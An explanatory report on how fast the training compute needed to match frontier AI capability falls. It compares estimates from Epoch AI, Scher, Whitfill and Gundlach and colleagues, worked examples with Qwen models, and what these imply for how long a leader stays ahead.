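# The falling cost of replicating frontier AI capability, and how long a lead lasts

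## What replicating a frontier capability means and what it costs

Replicating a frontier capability means training an AI model that performs as well as the world's best models did at some earlier date. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, counting only released models unless stated otherwise. The first developer to reach a level of capability is the leader at that level, and any developer that reaches it later is a follower. The leaders have mostly been large American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Followers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, which release many of their models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters.

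Followers often replicate a frontier capability with less computing power than the leader used. How much less they need, and how soon they catch up, matters to a company deciding whether a lead is worth the expense, and it also matters for safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power and capabilities, gives an example: if methods improve fast and spread easily, then soon after the best models can help a novice develop a biological weapon, novices will have enough computing power to train such a model themselves.

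### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant until post-training makes it useful. Developers usually start post-training with examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model is called inference, whether it answers a one-line question or does a day of software work.

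Training compute is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, used to train a model on specialised chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed. Denain and Wu assume they reach 15 to 35% of it in pre-training, and less in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts.

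A pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that run at a quarter of a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a reported figure for Nvidia's H800. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs a little over $22 million. But the rent could plausibly be anything from $1.50 to $3.00, and the chips could run at anything from 15% to 35% of their peak. Together, these ranges put the cost between $12 million and $56 million. This is one reason researchers prefer to compare efficiency in FLOP.

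More training compute generally makes a more capable model. When capability is plotted against compute, models built with the same recipe (algorithms and data) lie roughly along a rising line. A better recipe moves the line to the left, and Epoch AI calls the size of that move the compute efficiency gain. A developer can use the gain to reach the same capability with less compute, or to get more capability from the same compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, although the two took the same amount of training compute.

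### How a capability index works

To say that one model replicates another's capability, we need a way to tell that the two are equally capable. A single test, or benchmark, is useful for this only for a limited time, because models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or close to 100% on an easy one. Most benchmarks reach that ceiling within a few years of their introduction, some within months. A capability index addresses this by combining scores from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

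The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, the steeper one, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from an expected 20% to 80%; on WeirdML it needs about 35. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results. Since many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, even two models with no test in common end up on the same scale.

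The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes the other index in common use, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

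Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture what a model can do, though the scheme assumes it can. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. A follower can therefore match the leader's index score and still be well behind at the task a customer or an attacker cares about. Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models tend to be tuned to benchmarks more than closed ones. If so, the index makes those followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

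### Three costs that people confuse

Replication cost is the compute or money needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Quoted figures for it can refer to very different things.

The narrowest measure of cost is the final training run, which covers the pre-training and post-training of the model the developer released. The developer also pays for the research programme behind that run, including experiments at various scales, unreleased models, synthetic data (training text generated by other models) and staff salaries. Inference is a separate cost that grows with every user.

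Final training runs are a small part of research spending. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to final training runs. The same calculation gives 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller companies, based on their filings when they went public in January 2026. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments involve more idle time and failed jobs than a big production run does.

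Epoch AI has also compared three developers' spending on research compute with their other expenses. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports and are the least certain.

| Millions of dollars | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 |

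Compute costs at the frontier have since grown a great deal. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a reported compute cost of $6.8 billion for all of 2025.

An invented example shows how the confusion arises. A leader spends $2 billion to reach a new level of capability: $200 million on the final training run and $1.8 billion on experiments, abandoned models, data and staff. A year later a follower reaches the same index score with a final run of $20 million, and newspapers report that it did so for a tenth of the cost. That is correct for the final run, but the follower also spent $480 million on experiments, data and staff, so its whole programme cost $500 million, a quarter of the leader's. Comparing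 the follower's final run with the leader's whole programme would wrongly suggest a hundredth. Customers may still pay as much per task as before, if the new model's price per word is a third of the old one's but it uses three times as many words because it reasons at greater length before answering.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP it gives for o1, OpenAI's earlier model, a figure it describes as a guess. The ratio covers only training compute and leaves out what either company spent on working out how to train its model.

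It is harder to say how much of the exploration a follower can skip. In principle it should be able to skip a lot, since it can read the leader's publications, study the leader's model, or learn from the leader's success that the capability is possible. Its final runs should then take up a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

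### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed for an already reached capability level falls each year. If a level took 10^25 FLOP last January and takes 10^24 this January, catch-up progress was tenfold. Published estimates vary widely, though most are several-fold a year or more. Catch-up progress can still be observed by waiting until someone matches an old score and checking how much compute they used.

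Frontier progress is the part of the best models' improvement that comes from better methods and data rather than more compute. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require training a model with today's compute and last year's methods, which nobody does. Occasionally, two releases allow a rough comparison. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception, and Epoch AI holds that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues place GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65 on their original scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of frontier progress. Better methods must account for much of that, although GPT-5 also uses more compute for reasoning each time someone uses it.

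The two kinds of progress can run at different speeds, because an improvement may shift some parts of the line of capability against compute more than others. A follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique known as distillation, while the leader has no stronger model to train on. The follower also knows that the target is reachable, and may know which approaches failed. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary, since its developer was trying to get there first. Part of the measured saving comes from removing that waste.

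Suppose that ten times more compute raises a model's score by 10 index points, and that the compute needed to match last year's best score falls tenfold in a year. Suppose also that general improvements available to everyone account for a factor of three, and that the rest of the reduction comes from training on the leader's outputs. The leader benefits only from the factor of three, so it gains about 5 points with an unchanged compute budget, while a follower needs 90% less compute to match the old record. Catch-up progress is therefore faster than frontier progress that year, even though both come partly from the same discoveries. A scale-dependent improvement, which is a better method whose savings grow with the amount of training compute, instead favours whoever runs the largest training runs.

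### Lag, gap and catch-up time

Three measures describe how far behind a follower is. The follower lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability level. The capability gap is the difference between them, in index points, on the same date. The catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped advancing.

In the following invented timeline, the leader had stood at 90 points a year before the first row.

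| | Leader | Follower | Follower lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 100 | 90 | 12 months | 10 points |
| Start of year 2 | 110 | 100 | 12 months | 10 points |
| Start of year 3 | 130 | 110 | 12 months | 20 points |

During year 2 the leader speeds up, so the gap doubles to 20 points while the lag stays at one year. If the leader now stops at 130, the catch-up time depends only on the follower's pace. It is two years at 10 points a year, or eight months at 30. A newspaper could truthfully report that the follower is a year behind, that it has fallen twice as far behind, or that it could catch up in eight months.

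Dividing a gap by the leader's rate of advance gives a rough estimate of the lag, if that rate has been steady. When Ho and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale and the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months.

Suppose that, in the same timeline, the follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and the compute needed for any given level falls tenfold a year. Each January, the follower then has just enough compute to reach the level the leader reached 12 months earlier. The lag stays at 12 months even though the compute needed to reach 100 points falls to a tenth of the original after one year and a hundredth after two, and more and more developers can pay for it.

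Copying quickly does not remove the lag either. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to start a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader kept improving. The leader can also adopt whatever its followers publish.

Replication cost can fall without the follower lag shrinking. The cost is what it takes to reach a fixed level of capability later, whereas the lag depends on two developers who are both advancing. The lag shrinks only if the follower covers the same ground in less time than the leader took.

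## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Most published estimates of catch-up progress lie between 3× and 60× a year, where 3× means that the same capability takes a third of the training compute one year later. To estimate the rate, some researchers pick a capability level and track how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it changes over time. Others fit a statistical model relating capability, compute and date to data from many AI models, and calculate the rate from that.

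Some papers give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. A halving time of 7.6 months corresponds to 3× a year, 3.6 months to 10×, and 2 months to a little over 60×. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years at 3× a year, 10^23 at 10×, and 3 × 10^21 at 60×.

### Fitting a statistical model

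The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They fitted the equation

L = E + A / (N·q_N)^α + B / (D·q_D)^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The quality of the methods enters through q_N and q_D, so doubling q_D helps as much as doubling the training text. The paper assumes that both grow exponentially with the calendar date, at the same pace for every developer.

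*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months across 231 models, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×, calculated from updated data. The 3× figure is now mostly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and it leaves out post-training, including all the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

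Anson Ho, the first author of that paper, also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which replaces loss with a capability index. There Ho and colleagues use a simpler equation:

C = k·ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its recipe. The constant k determines how much extra compute raises capability. To estimate k separately from b, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, on the grounds that each generation shares one recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

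The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4×, and estimating it from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Other reasonable choices also change the central estimate. Tracking the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones gives 9×. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives about 3×. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, but compute has risen over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate.

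### Following the cheapest model

The direct approach needs no theory of how compute produces capability. Ho and colleagues took narrow bands of their capability scale, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the first model, picked out every later model that used less training compute than all the earlier ones, and fitted a line through these models. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by a median of about 10× a year, but the rate in individual bands ranged from 2× to 400×. The paper reports these results in an appendix and describes the method as quite unreliable.

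The main result of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, comes from much the same calculation. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The data cover models released from March 2023 to September 2025. For each threshold on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had.

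| Index score to reach | Period covered by the trend | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
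| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16×. Scher also calculated an average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to thresholds with better data and none to thresholds of 50 or above. That average is 57×, rounded to "60×" in the title. After also considering earlier research, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

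Ho gave another estimate in a 2026 Epoch AI essay, judging from the literature that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This counts all training compute, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but thinks it unlikely to be a coincidence that different methods all find rapid progress. Case studies also find rapid progress, though some give slower rates. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives 2× to 5× a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

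| Estimate | Data | Central figure | Range | Halving time at the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Mostly 2023–2025 | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months |
| Scher, from the data | 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | 2× to 30,000× | 2 to 3 months |
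| Scher, overall view | Data and earlier research | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months |
| Ho, overall view | Earlier research | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

The ranges are of two kinds. Those for the direct method and Scher's data show how much the results vary between capability levels, while those for the two overall views are the authors' own 80% intervals.

Part of the disagreement concerns which models belong in the data. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues dropped models they knew were distilled, because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute of its own training run. Scher objects that followers learn from existing models, so an estimate of the compute needed to catch up should reflect that help. That seems right for catch-up progress, though not for frontier progress. The choice made little difference here, as the main estimate was 5× with the distilled models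 included.

### A worked example with two Qwen models

To check the 57× trend, Scher compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, both close to the lowest compute for their capability when they came out. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so pre-training took

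6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher added 10% for post-training, which gives 8.6 × 10^24.

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, and only those count towards the compute. Scher estimates that its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much as the older model's. With reasoning switched on, it still beat the older model on the benchmarks.

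An 11-fold fall in 7.5 months is a yearly factor of 11^(12/7.5), or about 47×. The halving time is 7.5 × ln 2 / ln 11, or just under 2.2 months. At 57× a year, an 11-fold fall would take 12 × ln 11 / ln 57, or 7.1 months, which is close to the actual 7.5. At 10× a year it would take about a year, and at 3× more than two years.

One pair of models cannot establish a trend, and Scher chose a pair from a developer known for efficient models. Still, the two models performed about equally well before post-training, so newer pre-training methods alone had cut the compute needed for that performance to roughly a tenth. Training the smaller model to reason then put it ahead.

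### How much single models matter

The rate of 30,000× in Scher's table shows how the direct method can go wrong. The first model to score 45 was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. Ho and colleagues give a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month for a year would be a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

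Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving Scher's results. Both models have a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but noted that dropping two models had still moved the average considerably.

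Scher also removed the record-setting models one at a time. At the capability threshold of 15, the rate stayed between 8× and 13× whichever model was removed. At 10, where only three models set the trend, it ranged from just over 1× to 10 million×. At 45, it was above 3,000× even without Grok 3. The median is fairly robust to such changes, but the averages are less so. The median is 13× using only the most reliable compute estimates, and 17× starting in July 2024.

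The method also has a bias that more data would not remove. It always selects the lowest compute estimate, so a model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to set the record. An early version of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200× a year, largely because two entries in Epoch AI's database were wrong. Missing data also makes the fall look too steep at the lowest thresholds. GPT-4 scored about 21, but it was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models that must have passed the lowest thresholds earlier had no compute estimate or no score. The trend at 5 therefore starts with the compute of a much better model than the threshold requires.

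The estimated pace also depends on the chosen performance threshold. In older work on image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that this choice could change the estimate about tenfold. Better methods look unimportant when the threshold is easy, because early models can soon reach it with extra compute alone. A hard threshold makes them look important, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it.

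Shah suggests giving separate rates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. A single rate doesn't describe either case well. For a developer trying to catch up with an efficient leader, the median is a better guide than the weighted average.

### What an equal score can hide

If developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, the compute needed for a given capability will appear to fall faster than it really does. Shah raised this objection to Scher's figures, and added that benchmark questions might leak into the training data over time. Scher agreed that both are important limitations.

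Ho and colleagues tested for such tuning in late 2025. They scored models separately on recent benchmarks for which leading developers had published results and on benchmarks the developers had not reported. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is equivalent to about twice the training compute (e^(0.12/0.168), with k at 0.168). If the whole advantage had appeared within one year, a true rate of 5× would have looked like 10×. If it built up over several years, the effect on the annual rate would be much smaller. In 2026, Ho thought that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

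Reasoning models use more compute every time they answer. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting, and running the whole index took about 60 million output tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, against 8.5 million on Qwen2.5-72B. At the prices Scher considered most representative, that cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. The newer model therefore cost about 11 times as much to run on the same tests, although Alibaba had cut the training compute 11-fold.

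Scher does not think this matters much for catastrophic risks, because a dangerous task would be cheap to run in any case. One study of AI-written attacks on software, for example, put the cost at about $24 per successful attack. Shah replied that models were still far from the point where running costs would be irrelevant, and that these costs do matter for commercially useful work. Both positions make sense because they concern different uses. A criminal who needs one successful attack can ignore a bill of a few dozen dollars, but a company that runs the model a million times a day has to consider the cost of each run.

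Epoch AI's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, and developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for post-training. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the analysis, with Grok 4 as an exception, so the omission probably made little difference for that period. It matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. If a new model used as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, an apparent tenfold saving would really be fivefold.

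Estimates that ignore post-training altogether err in the opposite direction, because they also miss its gains. The few separate estimates of those gains are rough. Epoch AI lists one estimate that the earliest reasoning models saved about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and another that single post-training techniques were usually worth 5× to 30×. Neither is a yearly rate. Anthropic has published a yearly figure of 3×, but calls it informal and gives no reasoning.

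### When developers differ in the quality of their methods

The most serious objection to the 3× estimate is that it assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and that the resulting error could be large.

Suppose a developer with excellent methods can build the best product with a modest amount of training text, while a weaker competitor uses far more text to try to make up the difference. Large amounts of text will then be correlated with weak methods in the data. More text will appear to help less than it really does, so the statistical model will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimate the rate of progress. If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, the model will underestimate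 the rate.

Whitfill gauges the size of the error from the exponent β, which measures how much a model improves with extra text. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. They calculated the rate of progress in using text efficiently by dividing another fitted number by β, so if their β is about nine times too small, their rate would be about nine times too large.

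That ninefold error applies to the logarithm of the yearly factor. If it applied to the whole of a 3× estimate, the corrected yearly factor would be 3^(1/9), an improvement of only about 13% a year. At that rate, the training compute needed for a fixed capability would take around 19 years to fall tenfold.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The original paper instead attributes the difference in β to the scale of the models in its data. The bias could also run the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimation method gave 93% when better training methods coincided with less text, and 16.5% when they coincided with more. Ho, whose work Whitfill criticizes, calls the objection potentially devastating but still thinks a rate of several-fold a year is more likely, because other estimation methods also point to one.

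The *Rosetta Stone* estimate is less exposed to differences between developers, because it estimates the value of extra compute from models that share a training recipe. The direct method does not need that value, but differences between developers still affect it because it depends on which models come first. When an efficient company matches a wasteful one, the measured saving includes a difference in skill that already existed. Even so, a rate of 13% a year is very hard to reconcile with an 11-fold saving in seven and a half months at a single company.

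### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher predicted the least compute that anyone would have used to train a model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released exactly a year before that date, had scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and no model had reached that level with less. Shah predicted the same quantity, taking Scher's data at face value.

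| | Central forecast | Fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The two disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah added that a forecast of benchmark scores would tend to overstate real catch-up progress.

The exact question no longer has an answer because the index changed before the deadline, and a score of 65 on the old scale does not correspond to 65 on the new one. Version 4.0 replaced three of the index's ten benchmarks with less familiar ones, and the leading model, GPT-5.2, scored only 51 on it, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

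A substitute is to use Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small model that has since matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp itself. It uses 3 billion parameters at a time and scores 37 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page, which reproduces Artificial Analysis data. The two are about level on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 144.7, with an interval of about three points either way, and its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the hosted version of the small model 144. Alibaba released the hosted version on 25 February 2026, five months into the forecast year.

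Artificial Analysis gives no training compute for the small model, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 3 billion active parameters take 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If Alibaba used about as much compute as for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has nearly the same number of active parameters, the total was around 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be a fivefold fall in five months. The total is within both 80% intervals but above both central forecasts. Training on about 11 trillion tokens would match Scher's central figure, and about 17 trillion would match Shah's. The total would exceed the top of Shah's interval only if Alibaba used more than 55 trillion tokens.

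That left seven months for someone to do it with less compute. One candidate is K2 Horizon 7B, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* scores it at 263 on a newer index, slightly above Google's Gemma 4 31B at 254, and Gemma had already scored well above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the previous index. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much compute per token as the model with 3 billion active parameters, so K2 Horizon would have taken less compute to train only if the university used fewer than about 19 trillion tokens. MBZUAI (2026) announced that it had published the training data and methodology along with the model, so outsiders should be able to check whether it did.

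Both forecasts therefore look reasonable, and neither can yet claim to have beaten the other.

### A defensible range

The best single estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given score on a broad capability index has fallen about 10× a year since 2023, with a defensible range of 3× to 50×.

Rates below 3× are difficult to defend because pre-training alone improved at roughly that pace before 2023, and followers have since gained a great deal from post-training as well. Recent small models also suggest a rate of at least 3×. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B would have used more than a third of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training compute only if Alibaba had trained it on more than 70 trillion tokens, about four times as many as it used for Qwen2.5-72B. Ho and Scher both extend their intervals down to 2×, which sensibly allows for benchmark tuning and uncounted post-training compute.

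Rates above 50× appear at only three of Scher's twelve thresholds. One of those has three record-setting models, and another starts with Grok 3. A fall this fast can happen when the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently, but a follower should not count on it when the leader is efficient.

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a much lower rate of about 2.5× a year. This does not contradict the range above, because half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models. Tadepalli chose that weighting because the paper is about how much work AI systems can do with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli also found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

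The cost of replicating a capability depends heavily on how fast the compute it requires falls. If a capability first required a $22 million training run of 10^25 FLOP, then two years later, at the same price per chip-hour, the final run would cost about $2.4 million if the compute required fell 3× a year, $220,000 at 10×, and $9,000 at 50×.

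## Where the efficiency gains come from and who can use them

A yearly rate shows how much less training compute is needed but not why, and the cause matters to followers. Small developers gain little from methods that save compute only in very large training runs, but better training data can help anyone who can obtain it.

### Savings that grow with scale

When a better recipe raises the line of capability against compute without changing its slope, it cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the factor grows with capability. Suppose an old recipe scores 50 points with 10^21 FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while a new recipe starts from the same point but gains 20. The new recipe needs a tenth of the old recipe's compute to reach 70 points and a hundredth to reach 90.

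| Score | Compute with the old recipe | Compute with the new recipe | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| 70 | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10× |
| 90 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 100× |

If everyone adopts the new recipe, a leader with 10^23 FLOP rises from 70 points to 90, and a follower with 10^22 FLOP rises from 60 to 70. The gap doubles, even though the follower now matches the leader's old score with a tenth of the compute. The saving depends on the capability level, not on who is trying to reach it. A follower that has the reduced amount of compute gets the whole saving, while a developer with only 10^21 FLOP gets nothing.

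### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that real improvements behave this way. It compares the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, which the Transformer replaced from 2017 onwards. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before, while a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token in its input.

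The researchers trained small models of both designs on the same web text and measured their loss. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP the advantage was 26×. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A / C^a

where L is the loss, C the training compute and A a constant. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent a came out at 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives the growth of the advantage: each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies it by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

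Most of the other changes they tested made little difference. When they reverted four parts of a modern Transformer to older versions one at a time, the individual efficiency losses multiplied to 3.4×. Reverting all four together reduced efficiency by only 1.3×, and this factor hardly changed with scale. Multiplying the gains that different papers report for different tricks therefore overstates the total.

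The other big scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow about equally, so the same developer would increase each roughly tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at the largest scale they consider.

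Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23× a year, for models that reach about 10^23 FLOP. For 2017 to 2025, they account for 21,400×, with the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing making up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A revised version of the paper lowers the 2012–2023 total to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The Transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10^17, five and six orders of magnitude short of 10^23. Even if the curve must match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller lowers the revised total from 3,360× to 485×, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic but still gives the result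 considerable weight, partly because earlier work also found that some designs scale better than others. The finding that the advantage grows is much more certain than any figure for 10^23 FLOP.

A developer that never increased its compute would have gained far less efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 21,400-fold gain with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which is only 155-fold and comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

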